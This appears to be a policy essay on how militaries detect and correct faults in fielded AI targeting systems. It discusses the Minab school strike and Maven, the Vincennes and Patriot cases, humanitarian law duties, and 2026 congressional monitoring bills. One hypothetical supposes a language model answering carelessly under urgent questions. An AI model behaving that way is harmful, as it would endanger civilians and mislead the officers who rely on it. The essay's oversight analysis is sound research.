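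Supporters of the cuts argue that the programme restricted soldiers too much. One supporter, quoted by War on the Rocks, said its limits "go beyond international law". McNerney and colleagues agree that the military's procedures for assessing civilian harm went further than the law of war requires. This is a serious objection to limits that stop a soldier from firing. It is a weaker objection to counting the dead afterwards, although counting also takes aircraft and analysts away from the fighting. Commanders also have military reasons to want the count, because a drone that mistakes farmers for fighters wastes weapons and leaves the real fighters alive.

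Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep the programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told ProPublica it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. That is plausible, but the programme was barely complete when the cuts began, so there is little evidence of how much harm it prevented. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, says what remains of it has almost no influence on operations.

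Just Security reports that the programme's legal and policy framework is intact but that its resources have shrunk drastically. The Pentagon still publishes an annual count of civilian deaths. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that leaves out everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Because earlier counts fell far short, the new one is better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

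The reduced centre has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Such a tool could help with tasks that officers used to do badly, such as reading Arabic posts, finding a neighbourhood under its local name or searching several strike logs at once. It would do harm if it were trained on past decisions, because assessors rejected many reports on the grounds that a short video showed nobody. It could then reject sound reports faster than people did, and fewer staff would be there to notice the errors.

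Rose and Allam reported in August that criticism of civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the programme. However, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation in September when a group of Western countries met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had co-founded the group.

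## Whether known failures get corrected

Once a military knows that a system is failing, it can act immediately on what little it knows, or wait until it can make a more precise repair. In Kwik's drone case, a commander could ground the drones right away, but engineers had to find the cause before they could retrain the software. Quick measures protect people until a slower repair lets the military use the system again.

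### Seven kinds of correction

The simplest correction is to warn users. Headquarters tells every unit, for example, that the software often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in snow. The system stays in service, so the warning protects civilians only if operators read it, remember it under pressure and have another way to check what the software shows them. A warning may also lead some operators to reject good advice from the software, and others to assume that the software is reliable in any situation the warning doesn't mention.

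A restriction forbids certain uses, such as attacks in one province or on one type of vehicle. Commanders can order it, or engineers can build it into the software so that a drone turns back at a set boundary. A built-in restriction doesn't depend on anyone remembering it, but it can fail if the enemy jams satellite navigation, because the drone may be unable to detect which side of the boundary it is on.

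Suspension takes the system out of use while people look for the cause. It is the safest first step for the people the system endangers, unless the unit replaces it with something worse. It is also hard to sustain if nobody can do the work by hand any more. With Maven, 20 people in one American unit did the work of 2,000, and the unit could not quickly add another 1,980 people if someone found a fault.

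Engineers can also return to an earlier version of the model, if they have kept one that still works with the rest of the software. This helps only if an update introduced the fault. Kwik's drones already had their fault when they passed their first tests, so there was no sound earlier version. Going back also restores the problems that the update solved. A drone might stop attacking lorries that carry tyres, but again overlook tanks with tyres on them.

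To correct the fault itself, engineers collect examples of situations in which the model fails, label them correctly and retrain the model on them. But retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can get worse at something it used to do well. Suppose engineers remove a fault that appears once in 2,000 engagements, but the new version has another that appears once in 1,000. A thousand tests would have about a 37% chance of missing the new fault, and over a campaign of 17,000 engagements the expected number of failures would rise from 8.5 to 17. Operators would also still be watching for the old fault instead of the new one.

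In a renewed review, lawyers and testers decide whether the original approval still holds. The review changes nothing until it ends, but it can turn a commander's temporary restriction into a rule for every unit. Withdrawal removes the system for good. Units then need a replacement, and the military has to find every copy, including any given to allies.

The times below are rough judgements, and they assume that headquarters can reach the units concerned.

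| Correction | Likely time to take effect | What people need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | Hours | Roughly what goes wrong |
| Restriction by place or target type | Hours to days | Where, or against which targets, it goes wrong |
| Suspension | Minutes to hours | That a serious fault is likely |
| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to days | That the fault arrived with an update |
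| Retraining | Days to months, including tests | The cause, or at least which examples to train on |
| Renewed review | Weeks to months | Enough about the fault to judge the risk |
| Withdrawal | Months | That no milder measure is enough |

Suppose a group of drones attacks 20 targets a day and misidentifies a civilian once in 40 attacks, or about once every two days. If the drones keep flying for the 30 days that engineers need to retrain and test the software, the expected number of mistakes is 15, compared with zero if commanders suspend them on the first day. A military should therefore suspend or restrict a system first, even on weak evidence, and lift the measure once a tested repair is ready.

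### The USS Vincennes, 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 because its crew mistook it for a fighter diving towards the ship. American officials acknowledged the same day that the plane was an airliner, but they could not yet explain why several crew members had reported that it was descending.

The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded on tape its radar tracks, the transponder signals it received and many of the operators' actions. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry used these tapes to establish that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. He completed his report by the end of July, less than four weeks after the attack, and the Pentagon released a censored version in August. Without the tapes, he would have had to rely mainly on witnesses who sincerely remembered the plane descending.

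The tapes showed what the crew got wrong but not why. Fogarty's inquiry pointed to stress and expectation, since the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It also found that the large screens did not display altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and work out whether it was rising or falling. Later analysts suggested another cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and the old number had passed to a military plane that was descending far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the military plane instead of the airliner.

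Each explanation needs a different correction. Training might help a crew under stress, but it would do little to fix a display that hides a plane's climb or a network that reuses track numbers too soon. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into better altitude displays, and in 1990 the Navy began a long research programme on tactical decisions under stress. Changing how crews train and what their screens show took years, although the event was reconstructed within weeks.

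An earlier correction may have contributed to the disaster. In May 1987 Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had not fired at the approaching plane. American commanders then made clear that captains should not wait for a hit before defending their ships. This addressed the failure on the Stark but made it more likely that a crew would fire at a plane that posed no threat.

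### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars and shot it down. The invasion of Iraq was only days old, so any correction had to work almost at once. A day or two later, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane. On 2 April, ten days after the first loss, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

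In the second misclassification, unlike the first, the system reported a ballistic missile, so a warning about false radar-homing missiles would not have saved White. A broader order, such as a ban on automatic fire unless another radar confirmed the target, might have. But it would also have slowed the defence against real missiles, which leave a crew very little time to react.

The battery's crew kept the launchers on standby as a precaution, according to *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was still in its automatic firing mode, so it fired. The precaution depended on everyone remembering that the system could fire automatically once the launchers were ready.

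One weakness was much older than the war. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic procedures and the training of operators to trust the software. Those procedures suited a mass missile attack, but in 2003 Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the computer had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine for real missiles.

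Neither Aegis nor Patriot used machine learning at the time. Engineers had written Patriot's rules for classifying targets, so they could find and narrow the rule that misclassified a Tornado as a missile. A neural network has no such rule to edit, so a similar repair would require retraining. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how militaries respond to a known failure than of how AI fails.

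### Why American missiles hit the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 deaths, most of them children, while Iranian officials reported 168. The error seems to have been in the choice of target. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage from an attack on the naval base next door.

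Reports give three explanations: outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much trust in Maven. The evidence is strongest for outdated intelligence. American records still listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school once stood inside the Guard's base, but a wall separated the two by 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed and Livingstone cites. Military Times reports that the school also had its own website and was active on social media.

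Years before the strike, a military intelligence analyst recorded differences at the site, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The platform staff use to develop targets also displayed alerts that some intelligence was out of date. Three sources told CNN that commanders ignored repeated alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. KEYT, which carried CNN's reporting, adds that commanders were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The military therefore knew before the attack that some of its intelligence was out of date, although the commanders may not have known that this particular record was wrong.

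The second explanation is that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg's September investigation reported this and linked it to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its team from ten people to one. The cut made a thorough check nearly impossible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. At half an hour per target, checking them all would take 500 hours, which is little more than a week for ten people but about three months for one. Still, nobody can say that the full team would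 have caught this error, because it would have needed the list in time and would have had to look beyond the military's own records.

The third explanation is reliance on Maven. Bloomberg's sources said the software took in the false record and recommended attacking the school, among other sites, on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes when it had taken hours in earlier wars. By contrast, the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who worked from outdated information. They said public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed its new walls and separate entrance.

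The two accounts are compatible. Software can work as designed and still recommend a site that the official record wrongly lists as a military base. But a process that takes minutes gives people less time to question a record that is eight or ten years old. Retraining the software would not have fixed the error, because the error was in the data it received.

The role of Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, is even less certain. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The newspaper also reported in March that investigators had examined whether any AI model was to blame. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. His view is consistent with every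 account above, since none describes software ordering the strike.

The Pentagon's inquiry remains unpublished, and AI's part in the strike is disputed. More than 120 House Democrats asked on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that in October officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. For now, the old record is a well-established cause, it is plausible that the staff cuts affected this target, and the charge of excessive trust rests on unnamed sources.

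### How soon the military acted on what it knew

The military had evidence of a strike on the school site almost immediately, an American official told the Associated Press in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Analysts completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week. By then there were signs that outdated intelligence was partly responsible, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent.

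The war went on for another month. American forces attacked roughly 7,500 more targets between 11 March and 6 April, after the military had reason to suspect its own records. Outsiders do not know how many of those attacks relied on old intelligence, or whether anyone rechecked the files first. Without investigating further, commanders could have held off attacking any building that nobody had compared with recent images. This would have slowed the campaign and reduced the number of targets, though far less than halting it would have.

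The inquiry may have slowed the spread of useful information. An officer from outside Central Command led it, and investigators began interviewing those involved in March. Central Command "locked down" what they learned and gave only a few officers access, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting. Commanders who were still launching strikes could have used that information. Investigators keep testimony confidential with good reason, since witnesses may otherwise adjust their stories. But headquarters can warn every unit that target records may be years out of date without revealing who said what.

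The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. The standard next step was a full review by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), drawing on all the available intelligence, but nobody had ordered one by early July. One source told CNN that the review could not run at the same time as the independent inquiry, which would explain a delay until April but not the three months after that. Another said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. An official said that the mistakes went back years and needed more examination. That would justify a thorough review but does not explain why the military waited to order one.

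Central Command eventually changed its procedures. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which builds Maven, to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more open-source information, and staff must do more to refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. The report appeared on 22 September, almost seven months after the attack, but it doesn't date the changes, so some may have come much earlier.

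More open-source information could help prevent this kind of failure, because the school's website and social media posts could have exposed the false record. More flags may help less, because commanders had already ignored the ones they had. Suppose Maven flags 300 planned targets because their intelligence is old, and three of them are civilian sites. A commander who overrides a flag will be right 99 times out of 100 and will learn to keep doing it. A firm barrier would be safer, such as software that keeps a flagged target off the strike list until a second person has signed for a recent image. Public reports do not make clear whether any of the new procedures work this way.

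The new checks could also create faults. Analysts may treat a target without a flag as verified, although Maven may have found nothing about it online. A village school with no website would then be in more danger than one that regularly posts online. An enemy could also create a fake civilian website for a real arms depot. The military can measure the first risk by running the software on a sample of schools and clinics whose locations it already knows, including some with no website.

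Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a false entry stays there until the staff who maintain them change it. Once a site is in the database as a possible target, staff may not look at it again until someone considers a strike, according to AlterNet's *'Total embarrassment'*. The check then comes at the busiest time. A military could instead give each target entry an expiry date, after which it could not be used until someone renewed it. This would move most of the checking into peacetime and expose old records before a war.

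### Who can correct a commercial model on a classified network

After Minab, Palantir and the Pentagon could change Maven because Palantir builds the software and works with the people who run it. A fault in the underlying language model is harder to correct, because the company that trained the model may have no access to the copy the military uses. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made some details of this arrangement public.

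Anthropic had long insisted that the government not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as AlterNet also reports. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, according to DefenseScoop. Officials normally apply that label to suppliers whose products an enemy might use for sabotage.

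In the lawsuit that followed, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, replied in a sworn declaration in March that it had no means of doing so. He said that Claude had no back door or remote "kill switch", and that Anthropic's staff could not log in to military systems or see what military users typed. The company could supply a new version, he said, but the government and its cloud provider would have to approve and install it. The declaration supported the company's side in the lawsuit, but his description is plausible because classified networks are separate from the public internet by design.

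On this account, Anthropic cannot detect a failure on the classified network unless somebody reports it, and it cannot verify that the military obeys its terms of use. Suppose that officers' urgent questions made a model careless, as in Kwik's second case. Anthropic might discover the same carelessness when civilian customers use the model, and warn the Pentagon. It could also train a better version, but the old one would keep answering officers' questions until the military replaced it.

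The military can make most of the quick corrections itself. It can warn users, limit the tasks it gives the model, switch to another approved version or turn the model off. Palantir can change the instructions and data that its software sends to the model with each question. These changes can be enough if the fault appears only with certain wording or tasks. The military would normally depend on Anthropic for retraining, because Anthropic has the expertise and the original training process. Anthropic's engineers would need examples of the failure from the military, and the most useful examples may be secret.

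Giving the company remote access would speed up repairs but create the danger that the Pentagon described in court. Even a well-meant repair could introduce a fault during an operation. It would be safer to let a few engineers with security clearances reproduce failures on the classified network. The contract could also require the company to report faults it finds elsewhere and the host to keep earlier versions ready for use. These terms would leave the decision with the military while making sure it hears about known problems.

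Withdrawal was slow even with a presidential order. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's technology, and the war with Iran began the next day. In March, Defense One (2026) described Claude as one part of the larger Maven system at Central Command. The order did not concern a technical fault, and officials might move faster if they thought a model was endangering people. But they would still have to remove the model from software that staff had built their work around.

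The military would also need a replacement for Claude. In the same week as Trump's order, xAI, which makes Grok, agreed to let the Pentagon use its models instead. A new model may avoid the old one's faults, but it has faults of its own, and tests on Claude are little help in predicting how Grok will respond to the same officers and data. If the military changes models during a war, it has to either use the new model while repeating those tests or go without a model until they are finished.

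## What the law requires once a system is in service

A military that keeps using software it knows to be faulty may be breaking the law. No treaty sets specific rules for monitoring military AI after it is fielded, so lawyers have to apply general duties in humanitarian law that predate such systems.

### Constant care and feasible precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I begins with the duty of constant care, which applies "in the conduct of military operations". Operations include not only attacks but also activities such as moving troops towards a front or surveying a town before an assault, so the duty continues between strikes.

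The rest of the article deals mostly with attacks. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and methods that limit incidental harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Article 52 adds a rule for buildings that civilians normally use, such as schools. If attackers doubt whether such a building is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is not.

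These duties continue after a system passes its legal review. Article 57 governs how a commander uses the system in each attack, and an approved drone may still be the wrong choice for a strike in a village on market day, when it is crowded with civilians.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duties to take constant care and precautions in attack as customary law, which binds every state. The United States does not accept everything in the protocol as custom, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Most of the argument about known faults therefore applies to its forces too.

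### When a military knows about a fault

Suppose reports from several platoons show that a type of drone keeps mistaking local civilians for fighters. Nobody could have foreseen the first mistakes, but commanders can now foresee more, and they must take that risk into account when they choose weapons for the next attack. They breach the duty of precaution if they change nothing when they could feasibly reduce the risk, for instance by keeping the drones away from villages.

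This argument is strong because it requires no new rule. A gunner who knows that a gun fires 200 metres to the left of its target has to allow for it, even if nobody knows why. Commanders can likewise act on a pattern in an AI system's mistakes before engineers have explained it.

The law is less clear about how much evidence commanders need before they must act. In the earlier example of pooled reports, one incident put the chance of a systematic fault at about 11%, and three raised it to about 95%. If such a fault would cause 15 mistakes in a month, the expected number of mistakes is between one and two at 11%, and about 14 at 95%. The law requires commanders to weigh the danger to civilians against how much a precaution would hinder their operations, though it doesn't prescribe this arithmetic. Even the weaker evidence would justify a minor precaution, such as a second look at each target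 near a village, but grounding the whole fleet during an enemy advance would require much stronger evidence.

The argument also doesn't prove that the military must stop using the system. If the only alternative is artillery that would destroy the whole street, the faulty drone may still be the more careful choice. The military breaches its duty by continuing unchanged when a feasible precaution was available, so a commander who has considered the fault and added a check has a good defence.

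Information about a problem may also fail to reach the people who need it. Before the strike on the school in Minab, an analyst had noted differences at the site, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, so they can't be blamed for ignoring it. The state has less of an excuse, because it decides how its intelligence systems are connected. It can hardly take constant care if it leaves its own warnings where planners won't find them.

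Commanders who were warned have less of an excuse. If CNN's sources are right that commanders ignored repeated alerts about old intelligence to save time, it is hard to argue that they did everything feasible to verify their targets. A planner could reasonably spend less time checking a missile launcher that was about to move, but the school was a fixed building, and recent images showed its separate entrance.

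### Whether commanders must look for faults

Lawyers can agree that a commander must act on a known fault and still disagree about whether anyone has to go looking for one.

On a narrow reading, the detailed duties in Article 57 apply to each attack separately. Commanders must use the information they have or can reasonably get about the target, the surroundings and the weapon. Once the attack is over, they have no legal duty to send a drone back to count the dead just to learn how well the software performed. They might do so for military reasons or because national policy requires it.

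The broad reading relies more on the duty of constant care, which continues throughout an operation. On this reading, a force that uses the same software every day has to pay attention to how the software affects civilians, so monitoring a system's results and passing them to other units would be part of complying with the law. Kwik bases much of Iterative Assessment on this kind of reasoning.

The two readings lead to different results if ten platoons each have one bad strike and nobody shares information about them. On the narrow reading, each commander may have acted lawfully, since none had evidence of a common cause. On the broad reading, the force as a whole failed to take constant care because it had the evidence but no way to combine it.

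The narrow reading is practical. Aircraft that look for victims can't look for the enemy at the same time, and a military that had to investigate every strike couldn't do so in a campaign with hundreds of targets a day. But the narrow reading can also reward ignorance, because if only known faults create duties, a military can reduce its duties by cutting the staff who find faults.

The phrase "reasonably available", from a declaration the United Kingdom made when it ratified the protocol, offers a middle position between them. The UK stated that commanders have to decide based on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. This includes a report on a shared network, for every commander who can open it, and a warning that headquarters could have sent in an hour. It usually doesn't include the result of a ground investigation that nobody has carried out.

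The law is best read as giving commanders a limited duty to look for problems. They should check more closely when there are warning signs, and when a system is new to a place where civilians live, because they then know least about what it will do. A state should also make sure that units can share reports. The law probably doesn't require anyone to examine every strike for software errors, and no court appears to have ruled on how far the duty goes for military AI.

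### The duty to investigate suspected war crimes

The Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, require states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected civilians, and to bring them to court or hand them over for trial. The ICRC's study of customary law describes a broader duty for states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own nationals or armed forces, and to prosecute the suspects if appropriate. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches.

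These duties help most when someone may have meant to do harm. An officer who uses targeting software to attack people known to be civilians is a suspect in a war crime, and the software is evidence. War crimes generally require intent or, according to some courts, recklessness, so nobody has committed a crime if a hidden fault makes a drone misread a shawl in a way no one could have expected.

Until someone investigates a strike, a military can't know whether a civilian's death was due to murder, a commander's carelessness or a software error. A credible allegation should therefore lead to at least a preliminary inquiry. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed many civilians. A German colonel had ordered the strike after an informant told his forces that only insurgents were present. The court found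 that Germany had a duty to investigate and had met it.

A prosecutor who finds that no one intended to kill civilians can properly close the case, even though the military AI involved remains in use with the same fault. The 2019 guidelines from the ICRC and the Geneva Academy recommend administrative investigations into possible violations that are not crimes. These investigations could examine software, training and records without needing a suspect. But the guidelines are not binding, and where no one broke any rule, the wish to avoid another mistake would give the military a stronger reason to investigate than the guidelines do.

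Witnesses may be more willing to explain a technical error to engineers than to a prosecutor. A military could therefore run a separate safety inquiry alongside a criminal one, as air forces often do after a crash.

### Monitoring proposals in Congress

The general duties leave a military to decide how to monitor its systems. In 2026, several members of Congress tried to set more specific requirements. The defence act for 2025 already required a yearly report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, with the first due by the end of 2025, according to DefenseScoop's (2024) account of the negotiated text. That helps Congress know which weapons the Pentagon has deployed, but not how well they work.

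Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on 8 June. It would require the Pentagon to monitor, "to the greatest extent possible", autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets. The weapons would have to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review of whether an attack complied with the rules. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would set standards for collecting data after weapons are fielded and run a central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour.

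The monitoring is meant to identify when "changes to the system design or operational environment" require more tests or another legal review. A weapon would also need a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differed materially from those its reviewers had approved. As under most existing rules, a new review depends on a change, so reports about a hidden fault in an unchanged drone might reach Schiff's repository without leading to a review. Congress could fix this by also requiring a review when there is new information about a weapon's performance.

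Schiff's bill would also give more work to an office that has lost about half its civilian staff. If the repository held thousands of reports and the office had too few people to compare them, the staff could miss a pattern as easily as individual commanders who never talk to each other.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require monitoring of more kinds of software than Schiff's bill, which was introduced six days later. It counts combining intelligence and recommending targets for lethal operations among "high-consequence" uses of AI, so it would clearly apply to Maven. The monitoring rules in Schiff's bill apply only to weapon systems. They would cover a weapon that suggests targets to its operator, but the Pentagon could argue that they don't cover a separate targeting program.

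Under Gillibrand's bill, a senior official would have to confirm in writing, before deployment, that monitoring mechanisms were in place and that logs were good enough for investigations and after-action reviews. Staff responsible for the software would need procedures for reporting anomalous outputs and the practical ability to pause it. Because monitoring would be a condition of approval, a programme couldn't put it off until after a serious failure. But the bill doesn't specify what to monitor, how often, or what result would require the military to suspend the software.

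Gillibrand's bill sets stricter deadlines for the companies that supply the most advanced models. They would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, tampering with training data and similar security incidents, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior". The Pentagon would then have a week to notify the armed services committees.

That rule could help with commercial models on classified networks, where the company can't observe how the military uses its product. Suppose civilian customers discover that a model answers less carefully when a question is urgent. The company might have to warn the Pentagon, but only if the behaviour posed a significant risk to national security or to the department's operations, people or systems. The definition of a reportable incident doesn't mention harm to civilians. The defense secretary could add it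 only by deciding that prompt notice was needed to protect national security or operations.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a third bill, which covers the certification, testing and use of autonomous weapons and requires monitoring after deployment. It matters most because the Senate Armed Services Committee largely copied it into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee also took substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

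Section 1647 of the committee's draft would set up an incident repository to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Just Security describes the repository's purpose as finding risks and errors and continuously improving the systems. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed it on behalf of an advocacy group as a way to track when AI systems "break down".

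Including near misses could let a headquarters detect a fault long before it learned of enough deaths to reveal one. Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets a day, 2% of the suggestions are wrong, and officers catch 90% of the wrong ones. Each day there will be 18 near misses and two mistaken attacks. If the military finds out about only one mistaken attack in five, after ten days it will know of four, but it could have recorded up to 180 near misses without anyone visiting a bombed house.

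Officers would have to note why they rejected a suggestion, since many rejections have nothing to do with software errors. Near misses are also a biased sample, because they include mistakes that people notice, such as a tractor labelled as a tank, but leave out plausible ones, such as a family home labelled as a weapons store. So the repository would still need information about what happened after strikes.

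The House bill was less detailed. Section 1502, championed by Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Another of her provisions, section 1524, would require an update of Directive 3000.09 to cover software meant to "materially influence" decisions about the use of force, and to address audits and traceability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as saying that extending the directive to mission planning would be a "big change". The update would close the gap that leaves targeting software outside the directive, but the Pentagon would decide the details.

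| Proposal | Systems covered | Information after fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting | Incidents, failures, unintended behaviour, and changes in the weapon or its surroundings |
| Gillibrand | High-consequence uses, including target recommendations | Whatever the monitoring set up before deployment collects, plus companies' reports on security and model behaviour |
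| Senate committee, section 1647 | Autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting | Failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| House, section 1502 | AI systems | Incidents and vulnerabilities |

### System failures and civilian harm

The Senate bills would require more recording of system failures than of harm to civilians. Just Security criticises related gaps. None of the bills systematically requires a civilian harm assessment when AI was involved, or a pre-deployment study of the likely effects on civilians. They also don't cover reviews or investigations after a strike to which AI contributed. Kelly's bill would write a civilian harm office into law but doesn't connect that office to the rules on AI.

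The criticism is largely right, although Schiff's bill is better on this point than most. The bill would have the test director help monitor for "unintended engagements with civilians and civilian infrastructure". It defines an unintended engagement as one that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law or the commander's intent allows. A drone strike on a farmer mistaken for a fighter would probably count, at least if the operators had sent the drone after fighters.

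The strike on Minab might be left out of the repository. The planners seem to have intended to hit that building, and Maven may have worked as designed on a false record, so an official could say that nothing had failed and no engagement was unintended. An error in the data can kill as many people as an error in the model, and a repository that omitted such cases would lack one of the best documented kinds of incident.

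The simplest remedy would be to require an entry for every strike in which assessors find that civilians probably died and AI contributed to the choice of target. Nobody would have to decide first whether the software was to blame. Analysts could then look for patterns, such as one model version appearing in too many entries. The remedy would depend on the assessments, which have often missed deaths, and the Pentagon now has far fewer people to carry them out.

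### The negotiated defence bill of December 2026

The separate Senate bills were unlikely to pass on their own. Their best chance of becoming law was to be included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes each year. Negotiators worked from the version the Senate committee had reported on 16 June and the one the House had passed on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise on 8 December.

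The compromise is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It would authorise $1.14 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The compromise was still a bill when it was released. Both chambers normally vote on such a compromise in December or January, and the president then signs or vetoes it.

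The committee's announcement doesn't mention AI or confirm that either section 1647 or section 1502 survived the negotiations, so both are best treated as proposals. Their numbers may also differ in the compromise, because negotiators renumber sections as they merge the two bills. For example, Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, lists a repository for test and evaluation data as section 215 of the House bill, but it is section 217 in the compromise. That repository belongs to the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center and is separate from the Senate committee's repository of AI incidents.

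One section of the compromise bill, Section 212, relates to public oversight of weapons in service. It deals with the deputy directors of the Pentagon's operational test office and the availability of the office's annual reports, which had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Those reports cover weapons in general, so Congress would learn more about AI from them only if the office tested AI systems and described the results.

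### What the international texts ask for

Governments have also agreed on several international texts about military AI. The United States led the drafting of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which was finalised in November 2023 and which more than 50 states have supported. It calls for testing systems across their "entire life-cycles" and says states should be able to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". For systems that keep learning, it recommends monitoring or similar processes to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded.

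Those are sensible measures, but the declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't require states to look for civilian harm or tell anyone when they have deactivated a system. Its main legal use may be as evidence of what is feasible. A government that has endorsed switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways would find it awkward to argue later that it could not have been expected to switch one off.

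The REAIM summits, a series of conferences on responsible AI in the military domain, have produced similar texts. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul includes "continuous monitoring processes" among the measures that states should discuss. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 principles that affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage risk assessments, testing and training. The principles are not binding, and the United States and China did not sign them.

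The UN expert group's December 2025 draft is more specific about reviews and investigations after a weapon enters service, though it covers only autonomous weapons. The final report dropped the draft's references to traceability. Investigators will find it harder to explain an incident if designers never made the weapon's decisions traceable.

| Text | On the period after fielding | Legally binding |
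|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "continuous monitoring processes", as a subject for discussion | No |
| REAIM principles, 2026 | Human responsibility and national oversight | No |
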